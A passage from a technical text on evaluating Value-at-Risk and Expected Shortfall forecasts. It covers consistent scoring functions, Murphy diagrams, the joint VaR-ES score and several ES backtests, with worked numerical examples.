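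Two strictly consistent scores can rank two forecasters differently, as quantile loss and the logarithmic score did earlier. Patton (2020) shows in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* that all consistent scores give the same expected ranking if both forecasters use correctly specified models, neither has estimation error, and one forecaster's information includes all of the other's. If any of these conditions fails, the ranking may depend on the score.

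Real forecasts almost never meet all three conditions. Every bank estimates its models from limited data, and two banks usually each know something the other does not. Patton calls sensitivity to the score "the norm, not the exception" in realistic settings. He found it in forecasts of US inflation, where the Federal Reserve's staff beat a survey of professional forecasters under squared error, and the professionals beat a survey of consumers. The ranking changed under other scores that are also consistent for the mean but penalise over- or underprediction more heavily.

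Someone who has already seen the losses can pick the score under which their favourite wins. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) therefore recommends choosing the score before looking at the data and telling the forecasters in advance. If the user knows what forecast errors cost, the score should reflect those costs. Patton likewise argues that asking for "the 99% VaR" is not enough, because an imperfect forecaster has to know which errors will count most.

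### Murphy diagrams

Another option is to compare the forecasters under all consistent scores at once. Every consistent score for VaR is a weighted mixture of elementary scores, one for each threshold θ, so it is enough to compare the elementary scores. A Murphy diagram plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every consistent score, because the weights cannot be negative.

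On a day with loss distribution F and true VaR q, a forecast v has the same expected elementary score as q unless the threshold θ lies between v and q, in which case its expected score is higher by |F(θ) − α|. In the two-volatility example, the careful forecaster's curve in the diagram is therefore never above the lazy forecaster's, so no choice of score can reverse their expected ranking.

In the earlier discussion of quantile loss, Anna reports 4.11 instead of 4.65 on turbulent days, and Ben reports 2.00 instead of 2.33 on calm ones. Ben's curve in the diagram is higher for thresholds between 2.00 and 2.33, by up to 0.0064. Anna's is higher between 4.11 and 4.65, by up to 0.0050, and the two coincide elsewhere. Ben does better under quantile loss because Anna's error covers a wider range of thresholds, while Anna does better under the logarithmic score because it gives more weight to low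 thresholds. The diagram shows which thresholds lead the two scores to rank the forecasters differently, but choosing between the forecasters still requires deciding which error is worse.

With real data the curves are noisy, especially at the 99% level, where a few losses determine their shape. Two curves may cross by chance, so formal tests are needed to compare them. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) uses the elementary scores to test whether one quantile forecast beats another under all consistent scores. *Murphy Diagrams* (Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues, 2017) extends the diagrams to joint forecasts of VaR and ES. Its test compares the forecasters at a grid of thresholds and corrects the p-values for multiple comparisons. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2021) reports that existing methods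 become unreliable as the number of scores grows, and that its own test keeps good size and power in realistic samples.

A clear win under every score is rare. Nolde and Ziegel note that it almost never occurred in the data examples of *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, and they prefer to choose a single score so that the comparison produces a decision. That seems right for a supervisor who has to approve or reject a model, but a researcher can publish the whole diagram.

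### Splitting the loss into parts

A lower average loss does not show why a forecast did better. It may contain more information about which days are risky, or its numbers may simply be closer to the right level. A decomposition of the average loss separates the two:

average loss = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the average loss of the best constant forecast, which depends only on the portfolio. The other parts come from grouping the days by VaR forecast and replacing each forecast with the actual α-quantile of the portfolio's losses on the days in its group. Miscalibration is how much this correction reduces the average loss. Discrimination is how much lower the average loss is for the corrected forecasts than for the best constant forecast.

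In the two-volatility example, uncertainty is 0.0484, and four forecasters have these expected losses:

| Forecast on calm / turbulent days | Violation rate | Expected loss | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 / 4.11 | 1% | 0.0484 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.00 / 5.00 | 0.3% | 0.0520 | 0.0036 | 0 |
| 2.05 / 4.11 | 2% | 0.0418 | 0.0018 | 0.0084 |
| 2.33 / 4.65 | 1% | 0.0400 | 0 | 0.0084 |

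The forecaster in the third row knows what kind of day is coming but reports the 98% quantile. This produces twice the right number of violations, so a coverage test would reject the forecasts given enough data. The test would not reject the lazy forecaster in the first row, whose expected loss is 16% higher. The decomposition suggests raising every VaR from the third forecaster by about 13%, which would fix the forecasts completely. No adjustment of the level can help the lazy forecaster.

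Actual VaR forecasts take a different value almost every day, so there are no ready-made groups. The usual solution is to fit a nondecreasing curve that converts each forecast into a corrected one. The curve is fitted and evaluated on the same losses, so even perfect forecasts always appear somewhat miscalibrated. A year of 99% forecasts has two or three violations on average, and a flexible curve can fit those few days almost exactly. The split is more useful with several thousand days, or at a level such as 95%, where each year has more violations.

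## Why ES has no loss function of its own, and the joint loss with VaR

Supervisors would like a score that ranks ES forecasts the way quantile loss ranks VaR forecasts, especially now that capital rules rely on ES. No score for ES alone can do this, a result that Fissler and colleagues credit to Weber (2006) and Gneiting. It follows from a short argument about mixtures that goes back to Kent Osband's 1985 doctoral thesis.

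### Mixing two portfolios

Suppose a quantity has a strictly consistent score and equals 2 under each of two loss distributions. If tomorrow's loss comes from either distribution with equal probability, the expected score of any report is the average of its expected scores under the two. Reporting 2 minimises both expected scores and therefore their average, so the quantity must also equal 2 under the mixture.

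VaR meets this condition. If the loss stays at or below 2 with probability α under both distributions, it does so under the mixture too. ES does not meet it, as an example at the 50% level shows, where ES is the average of the worst half of outcomes:

- Portfolio A always loses 2, so its ES is 2.
- Portfolio B loses 0 half the time, and 1 or 3 a quarter of the time each. Its ES is (1 + 3)/2 = 2.
- The coin toss between them gives a loss of 3 with probability 1/8, 2 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/8 and 0 with probability 1/4. The worst half of outcomes contains all of the 3s and three quarters of the 2s, so ES is (3 × 1/8 + 2 × 3/8)/(1/2) = 2.25.

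ES has no strictly consistent score. If it had one, the best report for the coin toss would be 2, but the true ES is 2.25.

The same thing happens with continuous losses at the levels banks use. A normal loss with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a 97.5% ES of 2.338, and so does one with mean 1.169 and standard deviation 0.5. Their equal mixture has an ES of 2.351. The difference is small, but ES could have a strictly consistent loss function only if the mixture had exactly the same ES as its two components.

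The result depends on which distributions the tester considers possible. If losses were known to be normal with mean zero, the 97.5% ES would always be 1.193 times the VaR, and one could divide each ES forecast by 1.193 and apply the quantile loss. But this assumes that the shape of the tail is known, in which case ES adds nothing to VaR. Gneiting's theorem applies to any class of distributions that includes all those with finitely many outcomes, or all finite mixtures of continuous distributions with bounded losses. He thought the result might partly explain why so little had been written about evaluating ES forecasts, and he was unsure how to compare them.

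### Why adding VaR helps

As shown earlier for quantile loss, ES is the smallest value of v + E[(L − v)₊]/(1 − α) over all v, and VaR is the v that attains it. For a mixture of two distributions, the same v must be used for both components. The mixture's ES is therefore higher than the average of the components' ES values unless their VaRs are equal, in which case one v minimizes the expression for both and the mixture's ES equals the average.

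If two distributions have the same VaR and the same ES, their mixture therefore has that VaR and ES too, so the argument against ES alone does not apply to the pair. This doesn't prove that the pair has a loss function. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* points out that this mixture condition is sufficient only under further assumptions, and that the mode, for example, satisfies it without being elicitable.

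Variance has the same problem as ES. A certain loss of 0 and a certain loss of 2 both have a variance of zero, but a coin toss between them has a variance of 1. Statisticians already knew that the mean and variance are elicitable together, because both can be computed from the averages of L and L², which are each elicitable. VaR and ES have no such conversion, and Frongillo and Kash had conjectured that a non-elicitable quantity could not be part of an elicitable pair without one. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (Fissler and Ziegel, 2015) disproved the conjecture by constructing joint scores for VaR and ES.

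### The joint score

Let v and e be the VaR and ES forecasts, and define

R = v + (L − v)₊/(1 − α)

This is the quantile loss divided by 1 − α. Its expected value, which we can call m(v), equals ES if v is the true VaR and is larger otherwise. In the sign convention used here, and up to a constant factor and terms without the forecasts, Fissler and Ziegel's scores have the form

S(v, e, L) = S₁(v, L) + g(e)(R − e) + H(e)

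S₁ is any consistent score for VaR alone, and it can be zero. H is an increasing, strictly concave function, and g is its slope. The middle term compares the ES forecast with R, a very noisy measurement of ES that is unbiased if the VaR is right. On its own, that term would favor enormous ES forecasts. H(e) offsets this by adding a penalty that grows with the ES forecast.

Patton, Ziegel and Chen (2017), in *Dynamic Semiparametric Models for Expected Shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*, set S₁ to zero and use H(e) = log e, so that g(e) = 1/e:

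S(v, e, L) = log e + v/e + (L − v)₊/((1 − α)e) − 1

The first term rises with the ES forecast and the second with the VaR forecast. The third is zero unless there is a violation, in which case it equals the excess loss multiplied by 40 (at the 97.5% level) and divided by the ES forecast. A given excess therefore adds less to the joint loss if the bank reported a higher ES.

As with the logarithmic score for VaR, multiplying all forecasts and losses by the same positive number leaves the differences between forecasters' scores unchanged. Patton and colleagues prove that, if VaR and ES forecasts are always positive, this is the only joint score with that property, apart from rescaling and added constants. In volatility forecasting, scores with this property have given Diebold–Mariano tests more power. The joint score also has no parameters for the user to choose.

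### Why the true pair has the lowest expected score

The expected logarithmic score is

E[S(v, e, L)] = log e + m(v)/e − 1

For any fixed positive e, the expected score is lowest where m(v) is lowest, which is at the true VaR. At that point m(v) equals ES, so the expected score becomes log e + ES/e − 1. Its slope in e is (e − ES)/e², which is negative when e is below the true ES and positive when e is above it. The expected score is therefore lowest when e equals the true ES, where the score is log ES.

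The proof for other choices of H has the same two steps. Since g is positive, a smaller m(v) always lowers the average loss, and since H is strictly concave, the best e is m(v). As with quantile loss, the average loss must be finite and the quantile unique.

The squared-distance score tried earlier failed because a forecaster could report 10 for both VaR and ES and get a nearly perfect score. With standard normal losses at the 99% level, the logarithmic score gives that forecaster about log 10 = 2.30 on average, compared with log 2.665 = 0.98 for the true pair.

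Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, had already proposed a joint score built from squares and products of the two forecasts. It contains a constant W that must be large enough for W times VaR to exceed ES. A value of 2 is enough for a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where the 97.5% ES is 1.58 times the VaR, but for any W, a heavy enough tail breaks the condition. Acerbi and Szekely showed only that the true pair is a local minimum. Fissler and Ziegel proved that it is the global minimum among pairs that meet the condition.

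### One day's score for two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters agree that tomorrow's loss has mean zero and standard deviation 1. The first assumes a normal distribution and reports a 97.5% VaR of 1.96 and an ES of 2.34. The second assumes a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and reports 1.99 and 2.73. If the loss turns out to be 3, the first forecaster's excess is 1.04 and the score is

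log 2.34 + 1.96/2.34 + 40 × 1.04/2.34 − 1 = 0.85 + 0.84 + 17.78 − 1 = 18.47

| Forecast (VaR, ES) | Score if the loss is 1 | Score if the loss is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (1.96, 2.34) | 0.688 | 18.47 |
| Student's t (1.99, 2.73) | 0.733 | 15.53 |

The normal forecaster does slightly better on the quiet day because its lower ES is penalized less. The t forecaster does better by 2.93 on the day with the large loss, which is enough to offset its disadvantage on 64 quiet days.

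If losses are normal, the normal forecaster has the lower expected score by 0.012. If they follow the t-distribution, the t forecaster has the lower expected score by 0.013. Both differences are tiny compared with the daily variation. In the t-distribution case, the daily difference has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level would need roughly 9,500 days, or 38 years, to detect the better forecaster 80% of the time, even though the normal forecaster's ES is 14% too low throughout.

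### Fitting models to the score

A strictly consistent score can also be used to estimate a model, as quantile loss is for CAViaR. Patton and colleagues estimate VaR and ES together by minimising the average logarithmic joint score over past days, without assuming a distribution for returns.

In their main model, tomorrow's VaR and ES depend on today's VaR and ES and on two surprises. The first is the difference between today's violation indicator and its expected value 1 − α, scaled by the VaR. The second is the difference between the ES forecast and a term that equals L/(1 − α) on days with a violation and zero otherwise. The size of today's loss therefore affects the new forecasts only if the loss exceeded VaR. In a simpler version, a single risk factor moves VaR and ES in proportion.

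In their tests on daily returns of four international stock indices from 1990 to 2016, these models forecast better than GARCH and rolling-window models. Taylor independently arrived at a similar method by fitting an asymmetric Laplace distribution. Maximising its likelihood is the same as minimising one of Fissler and Ziegel's scores.

### A better VaR can hide a worse ES

The Diebold–Mariano test used for VaR can also rank two pairs of VaR and ES forecasts by their joint scores. In their simulation, Fissler and colleagues used it at the 97.5% level to compare a forecaster who knows each day's mean with one who does not. The informed forecaster was in the green zone in 87% of simulated years and never in the red zone, almost the same result as with VaR alone.

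But the ranking is of pairs. For the logarithmic score, the expected cost of a wrong pair splits into two parts:

(m(v) − ES)/e + [log(e/ES) + ES/e − 1]

The first part comes from the error in VaR and the second from the error in ES. The table uses standard normal losses, for which the true 97.5% VaR and ES are 1.96 and 2.34. Its last column adds R to the logarithmic score, which gives another strictly consistent joint score because R is consistent for VaR.

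| Forecast (VaR, ES) | Error | Log score above the minimum | With R added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96, 2.10 | ES 10% too low | 0.0060 | 0.0060 |
| 1.87, 2.34 | VaR 5% too low | 0.0043 | 0.0143 |
| 1.80, 2.34 | VaR 8% too low | 0.0142 | 0.0474 |

The bank in the first row understates ES by 10%, yet it ranks ahead of the bank in the third row, whose ES is right. A supervisor who sets capital from ES would prefer the forecasts in the third row.

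The ranking of the first two rows depends on the score. The bank with the correct ES ranks above the bank with the correct VaR under the logarithmic score, but below it when R is added. The same problem arises for VaR alone, but the joint loss also requires choosing how much weight to give VaR.

Ziegel and colleagues recommend leaving out S₁ when evaluating ES, as the logarithmic score does. This reduces the weight on VaR but cannot remove it, because the expected score still contains m(v). Even without S₁, different choices of H can produce different rankings, so they draw Murphy diagrams for this smaller family of scores.

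Another way to isolate ES is to score both banks' ES forecasts with the same VaR forecast, so that a difference in VaR cannot affect the result. The best ES report is then m(v) instead of the true ES, but the two are close unless the shared VaR is badly wrong. With a shared VaR of 1.80, for example, the best report is 2.37, about 1.4% above the true ES. This method no longer evaluates each bank's complete forecast, but it compares the ES forecasts more directly.

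### Does a backtest need a score?

Gneiting's result reached the banking industry while the Basel Committee was deciding whether to replace VaR with ES. In March 2013 the trade magazine *Risk* reported in a headline that the proposed substitute for VaR could not be backtested. The Committee's proposal that October used ES to set capital but kept VaR for backtesting. Critics took the supposed impossibility of testing ES as a sign that the measure was flawed.

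Some researchers suggested replacing ES with expectiles, which are elicitable and generalise the mean as quantiles generalise the median. Acerbi and Szekely objected that an expectile treats a stock as a partial hedge for a call option on the same stock, even though both lose value when the stock falls. Emmer and colleagues also found too little evidence to justify replacing ES with expectiles in general.

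Acerbi and Szekely argued that the debate rested on confusing model selection, where elicitability matters, with backtesting, which checks whether a single model is right. VaR is elicitable, but banks and regulators backtest it by counting violations, without using the quantile loss. Counting works because a correct VaR forecast fixes the probability of a violation, and this doesn't depend on VaR having a loss function. A regulator also has to judge each bank's model on an absolute scale, which an average loss doesn't provide when banks hold different portfolios. Acerbi and Szekely supported their argument with three tests of ES forecasts, which generally had more power than the usual VaR backtest in their simulations.

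A test of whether ES forecasts are correct needs a statistic whose behaviour is known when they are correct, and such statistics exist. Fissler and colleagues concede that elicitability is not relevant to this kind of test.

They disagree about whether it is the right kind of test for a regulator. A bank whose internal model fails may have to use the standardised approach, which could be worse than the model it replaces. A model that ignores useful information, like the forecaster in their simulation who did not know the daily mean, can also pass every year. Only a comparison with other forecasts would show that much better ones were available, and that requires a consistent score. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) likewise treats elicitability as the foundation for evaluating forecasting procedures.

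Acerbi and Szekely accepted that a joint score is useful for selecting ES models, but they did not expect it to affect the regulatory debate. They seem right that ES should not have been disqualified for lacking a score. But they go too far in calling elicitability irrelevant to the choice of a regulatory standard, because regulation affects which models banks develop. If banks only have to pass a test of correctness, they have little reason to replace an acceptable model with a more informative one. Comparative tests would give them a reason, but when forecasts differ as little as those in the example above, the tests would need far more than a year of data to identify the better ES forecast.

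### Backtestability

*General Properties of Backtestable Statistics* (2017), a later paper by the same two researchers, formally defines "backtestable". A quantity is backtestable if some function of its forecast and the realised loss has an expected value that is zero when the forecast is exact and strictly increases with the forecast. Such a function is an identification function with the second condition added, so its average over many days indicates whether the forecasts were too high or too low. For VaR, 1 − α − 1{L > v} has this property wherever the loss distribution has no gaps.

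By this definition, ES alone is not backtestable, as the coin toss shows. If such a function had an expected value of zero at a forecast of 2 for both portfolios, its expected value at 2 would also be zero for the mixture, where the correct forecast is 2.25. Elicitability is related to testing after all, because any quantity that is backtestable in this strict sense must also be elicitable.

ES comes close, however, if the function may also use the VaR forecast:

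Z(e, v, L) = e − v − (L − v)₊/(1 − α)

Its expected value is e − m(v), which equals the error in the ES forecast if the VaR forecast is right. If the VaR forecast is too high or too low, m(v) is larger than ES, so the ES forecast looks lower than it is. An error in VaR can therefore make a good ES forecast look too low, but it cannot make an ES forecast that is too low look adequate on average.

Small VaR errors also have little effect, because m(v) is nearly flat around its minimum. With standard normal losses, a 97.5% VaR that is 8% too low shifts the result by only 0.033, as much as an ES forecast that is 1.4% too low would. A regulator can therefore test ES forecasts almost separately from VaR, and any resulting bias is always towards caution.

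## Testing whether ES forecasts are right

Unlike a correct VaR forecast, a correct ES forecast does not determine how often losses exceed it. Losses exceed the 97.5% ES on 0.97% of days if they are normal, but on 0.84% if they follow a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, so a tester who does not know the shape of the tail can't say how many such days to expect. More elaborate formulas don't solve the problem. As the coin toss between two portfolios shows, no function of the loss and the ES forecast alone has an expected value of zero if and only if the forecast is right.

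Every ES test therefore also needs the VaR forecast, a forecast of the whole tail, or an assumption about the losses.

### The average loss beyond VaR

On days when the loss exceeds a correct VaR, it equals ES on average. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, built one of the first ES tests on this fact. Their test uses the daily values behind Nolde and Ziegel's ES statistic, with eₜ for the ES forecast and σₜ for the volatility forecast:

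rₜ = (Lₜ − eₜ)/σₜ, on days with Lₜ > vₜ

The null hypothesis is that rₜ has a mean of zero. The alternative is a positive mean, which indicates that ES is too low. Dividing by volatility puts calm and turbulent days on the same scale.

The critical values come from a bootstrap. The tester shifts the observed values of rₜ so that their average is zero, draws thousands of samples from them with replacement, and divides each sample's average by its standard error. The p-value is the share of samples in which this ratio is at least as large as in the real data. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, but *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* notes that it requires correct VaR and volatility forecasts, and scaled shocks that are independent and share one distribution. A year of 97.5% forecasts also gives only about six violations,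 and six values allow just 462 different bootstrap samples.

A more serious weakness, which Dimitriadis and Bayer (2019) point out in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, is that the formula does not include the level α. Suppose losses are standard normal and a bank reports its 95% VaR and ES, 1.64 and 2.06, as its 97.5% forecasts. The reported ES is 12% too low, but losses above 1.64 average 2.06, so rₜ has a mean of zero and the test rejects no more often than it would for correct forecasts. A bank could use this to lower its capital requirement, although counting violations would show twice as many as expected.

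### Acerbi and Szekely's two statistics

Acerbi and Szekely divide each loss by the ES forecast instead of subtracting the forecast. In the sign convention used here, with N violations in T days, their first two statistics are

Z₁ = 1 − (1/N) × Σ Lₜ/eₜ

Z₂ = 1 − (1/(T(1 − α))) × Σ Lₜ/eₜ

Both sums run over the violation days. Z₁ divides by the actual number of violations, so it measures only their size. Z₂ divides by the expected number, so extra violations also lower it. Both are zero on average if the forecasts are correct, and negative values suggest that the bank understates risk. The two are linked by

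1 − Z₂ = (1 − Z₁) × N/(T(1 − α))

Z₁ tests whether ES is too low when VaR is right, so Acerbi and Szekely run it only after a VaR test. The alternative hypothesis for Z₂ is that ES is too low and VaR is right or also too low.

Both statistics have an expected value of zero if the VaR and ES forecasts are correct. But the null hypothesis also requires the whole forecast tail beyond VaR to be right every day, because the critical values come from simulating that tail. For each day, the computer draws a violation with probability 1 − α and, if there is one, draws its size from the bank's forecast. It simulates the whole record this way many times and counts how often the simulated statistic is lower than the observed one.

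This simulation is hardly necessary for Z₂. With 250 days at the 97.5% level, the 5% critical value is −0.70 for normal losses, −0.74 for a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom and −0.82 for one with three. Acerbi and Szekely therefore propose a fixed threshold of −0.70. The tester then needs only the ES forecasts and the losses on violation days, and the bank does not have to store a full distribution for every day.

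Neither statistic depends on the order of the days, and the simulated critical values assume that the days are independent. Acerbi and Szekely leave clustering to a separate check, typically by inspecting a plot of the violations.

### A worked example

Suppose the bank in the running example also forecasts VaR and ES at the 97.5% level. Over the same 250 days it had nine violations of this lower VaR, including the seven violations of its 99% VaR. On those nine days, the loss averaged 1.1 times the ES forecast. Correct forecasts would produce 250 × 0.025 = 6.25 violations on average, so

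Z₁ = 1 − 1.1 = −0.10

Z₂ = 1 − (9 × 1.1)/6.25 = 1 − 1.584 = −0.58

Since −0.58 is above −0.70, the test does not reject the forecasts. One more violation of the same average size would have brought Z₂ to −0.76 and led to a rejection.

About three quarters of the −0.58 comes from the number of violations. If the nine losses had averaged exactly the ES forecast, Z₂ would have been 1 − 9/6.25 = −0.44. With the expected 6.25 violations and losses 10% above ES, it would have been −0.10. The remaining −0.04 arises because losses on the 2.75 extra violations were also 10% above ES.

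Yet the sizes of the violations may be stronger evidence against this bank than their number. Correct forecasts lead to nine or more violations in 18% of years. If the forecasts are correct and their tail is normal, the losses on nine violation days average at least 1.1 times ES only about 3% of the time. A tester using Z₁ would then reject the forecasts at the 5% level, while the p-value for Z₂ is about 8%. If the bank instead forecast a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, an average this large would occur about 16% of the time, and the tester would not reject the forecasts with either statistic. This is why Z₁, unlike Z₂, has no single critical value that suits every tail.

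Z₂ has a stable critical value because it depends little on the tail. Random variation in the number of violations accounts for 98% of the variance of Z₂ when normal forecasts are correct, and 90% when Student t forecasts with five degrees of freedom are correct. Over one year, Z₂ is close to a count of violations, adjusted slightly for their size.

### Which errors the statistics detect

Acerbi and Szekely compared these statistics and a third, Z₃, with a count of 99% VaR violations in simulated years of 250 days. Z₃ requires a forecast of the whole distribution. To calculate it, they find the rank of each loss in that day's forecast distribution, for example the 98th percentile. They then use one day's forecast to convert all 250 ranks back into losses, and average the worst six to estimate that day's ES. They repeat this for every day and compare the estimates with the values that correct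 forecasts would give on average.

The table shows how often each test rejected forecasts based on nearly normal losses (a t-distribution with 100 degrees of freedom). The tests rejected correct forecasts 4.0% to 4.4% of the time. Acerbi and Szekely used Z₁ only where the VaR forecast was right.

| True losses | ES forecast too low by | Z₁ | Z₂ | Z₃ | 99% VaR count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% larger than forecast | 12% | – | 47% | 39% | 39% |
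| Three degrees of freedom, same variance | 19% | – | 12% | 49% | 12% |
| The same, shifted so that VaR is right | 22% | 70% | 20% | 60% | 21% |

Z₂ had the highest power when all losses were larger than forecast, because violations were both more frequent and larger. It did badly when only the tail was wrong. With three degrees of freedom and the same variance, there are more extreme losses but fewer moderately large ones. The forecaster's 97.5% VaR is about 7% too high, so the expected number of violations falls from 6.25 to 5.3 a year, but the average violation is larger. These two effects nearly cancel, so Z₂ averages only −0.12 even though the ES forecast is 19% too low.

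Acerbi and Szekely recommend either Z₁ with a VaR test or Z₂ alone, and would use Z₃ as a supplement. Their own results favour the combination with Z₁. Regulators moved from VaR to ES to capture the shape of the tail, and Z₂ was no better than a violation count at detecting errors in that shape.

### What a rejection means

A test that uses both the VaR and ES forecasts can reject because either is wrong. The table shows the expected results over 250 days for standard normal losses, for which the correct 97.5% VaR and ES are 1.96 and 2.34. The ES gap in the last column is the average of R − e, where R is the noisy measurement of ES from the joint score, so a positive value suggests the ES forecast e is too low.

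| Forecast (VaR, ES) | Error | Violations | Z₁ | Z₂ | ES gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96, 2.10 | ES 10% too low | 6.25 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.23 |
| 1.76, 2.10 | Both 10% too low | 9.7 | −0.03 | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| 1.64, 2.06 | 95% forecasts reported as 97.5% | 12.5 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.42 |
| 1.76, 2.34 | VaR 10% too low | 9.7 | +0.07 | −0.44 | 0.05 |
| 2.16, 2.34 | VaR 10% too high | 3.9 | −0.07 | +0.33 | 0.04 |
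| 2.06, 2.10 | VaR 5% too high, ES 10% too low | 4.9 | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.24 |

A VaR forecast that is too low can make a correct ES forecast fail the Z₂ test. In the fourth row, only the VaR forecast is wrong, but Z₂ averages −0.44 and falls below −0.70 in about a quarter of years.

An error in the VaR forecast can also hide an error in the ES forecast. When both forecasts are 10% too low, the losses beyond the VaR forecast include many moderate ones and average only 3% above the ES forecast, so Z₁ is close to zero. For Z₂, the problem arises when the VaR forecast is too high and the ES forecast is too low, as in the last row. The high VaR forecast removes enough violations to make Z₂ slightly positive, and the test rejects these forecasts in about 4% of years, less often than it would reject correct ones.

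Counting VaR violations separately helps to interpret the result. If the count is normal and Z₁ is clearly negative, the ES forecast is more likely to be wrong than the VaR forecast. But Z₁ is also negative on average when ES is right and VaR is 10% too high, and a year of data may be too little to detect that VaR error. Running both tests at the 5% level also raises the chance of rejecting correct forecasts to nearly 10%.

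The ES gap is best at separating ES errors from VaR errors, because small VaR errors hardly affect it. Nolde and Ziegel's joint test combines the ES gap with the violation indicator, so a tester can look at both parts after a rejection. However, the ES gap is noisy: with correct normal forecasts, its standard error after 250 days is 0.20, about 9% of ES, so a 10% error in ES is barely larger than one standard error.

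### Using a forecast of the whole tail

A bank that forecasts the whole tail gives the tester more to work with. Du and Escanciano (2017), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall: Accounting for Tail Risk*, average the violation indicators over all levels above α, just as ES averages the VaRs. *Extending the Limits of Backtesting* sets out the calculation. Let Uₜ be the probability that the bank's forecast gave to a loss no larger than the one that occurred. The cumulative violation is then

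Cₜ = (Uₜ − α)/(1 − α) if Uₜ > α, and Cₜ = 0 otherwise

At the 97.5% level, a loss at the 99.5% quantile of the forecast has a cumulative violation of 0.020/0.025 = 0.8, because it exceeds 80% of the VaRs between 97.5% and 100%. A loss just above the 97.5% VaR has a cumulative violation close to zero.

If the forecast distribution is right, Uₜ is uniform between zero and one, so Cₜ has mean (1 − α)/2, or 0.0125, and variance (1 − α)/3 − (1 − α)²/4. The test compares the average of Cₜ with this mean and takes critical values from the normal distribution. Du and Escanciano also test for autocorrelation in the cumulative violations, which would mean that tail losses cluster. In *New backtests for unconditional coverage of expected shortfall*, Löser, Wied and Ziggel offer a version whose distribution is known in finite samples, which avoids the large-sample approximation.

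The null hypothesis covers the whole forecast tail, so a rejection does not show that the ES forecast itself is wrong. The test also uses each loss's rank in the forecast distribution rather than its size in euros. If the forecast is standard normal, losses of 4 and 24 have cumulative violations of 0.999 and 1.000, although the larger loss is much stronger evidence that ES is too low. Errors at different levels can again offset each other in the average. If the forecast is normal but the true losses follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, Cₜ averages about 0.0146 instead of 0.0125. The standard error after one year is 0.0057, so the test would rarely detect the difference.

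### Counting violations at several levels

Kratz, Lok and McNeil (2016), in *Multinomial VaR Backtests*, test ES forecasts without needing a forecast of the whole tail. They use an approximation by Emmer and colleagues that replaces ES with the average of four VaRs. For the 97.5% ES, the VaR levels are 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. If all four VaR forecasts are right, an ES forecast from the same model should be roughly right too.

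The approximation is rather crude because it averages the VaRs at the lower ends of four equal slices of the tail. For standard normal losses it gives 2.19, 6% below the true ES of 2.34. But the test does not depend on this approximation. It sorts days into five bins bounded by the four VaRs, as Campbell did with other levels, and compares the number of days in each bin with the expected number. The null hypothesis is that every bin has the right probability and that days are independent.

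The running bank reports VaR at two levels, 97.5% and 99%, which gives three bins:

| Largest VaR exceeded | Days | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 241 | 243.75 |
| 97.5% | 2 | 3.75 |
| 99% | 7 | 2.5 |

Pearson's statistic squares the difference in each row, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results: 0.03 + 0.82 + 8.10 = 8.95. The 5% critical value is 5.99 and the p-value is 0.011, so this test rejects the bank's forecasts, although Z₂ did not. Nine violations is not an unusual number, but too many of them were large. The p-value assumes independence, but this bank's violations cluster.

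With four VaR levels and 250 days, each of the upper bins has an expected count of only 1.56, and Pearson's test rejects correct forecasts too often. Kratz and colleagues also consider the Nass test, which uses the same statistic but adjusts its distribution for small counts. Here it raises the 5% critical value from 9.49 to about 10.3. Their third version is a likelihood-ratio test that allows the forecast distribution to be shifted and rescaled. It has only two free parameters regardless of the number of bins. It was very powerful, but it rejected correct forecasts slightly too often in small samples.

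In their simulations, tests with at least four levels were much better than a single violation count at detecting incorrect loss models. They wanted a test that banks and supervisors could understand as easily as a violation count, and they do not claim that it has the highest possible power. Like a violation count, the test does not measure how far a loss exceeds the highest VaR. A bank whose VaRs are right up to 99.375% could still badly underestimate ES if it misjudged the losses beyond that level.

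### Regressing losses on ES forecasts

Dimitriadis and Bayer developed tests that can work without a VaR forecast. They adapted Mincer and Zarnowitz's 1969 method for testing forecasts of a mean. In that method, the tester regresses outcomes on forecasts and checks whether the intercept is zero and the slope is one. A slope below one means the forecasts move too much.

For ES, the corresponding equation describes the conditional ES of the loss instead of its mean:

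ES of Lₜ = γ₁ + γ₂eₜ

The null hypothesis is γ₁ = 0 and γ₂ = 1. Since no loss function exists for ES alone, Dimitriadis and Bayer add an equation for VaR and estimate both equations together by minimising the logarithmic joint score, but they test only the ES coefficients. The test statistic measures how far the estimated coefficients are from zero and one, relative to their estimated variance. In large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom.

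They offer three versions:

- The auxiliary test uses the VaR forecast to explain VaR and the ES forecast to explain ES.
- The strict test uses the ES forecast in both equations, so the bank does not have to report VaR.
- The intercept test fixes both slopes at one and estimates only the intercepts. It also needs no VaR forecast, and it allows a one-sided test for ES forecasts that are too low.

The strict test has no VaR forecast, so it uses the ES forecast to explain both VaR and ES. It assumes that only volatility changes from day to day, which makes VaR a constant multiple of ES. If the shape of the tail or the expected loss also changes, the VaR equation is wrong, and correct ES forecasts may not give coefficients of exactly zero and one. Dimitriadis and Bayer adjusted the estimated variance for this and simulated models with changing tail shapes. In those simulations, the strict test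 performed almost exactly like the auxiliary test, so the assumption seems to matter little for realistic daily returns.

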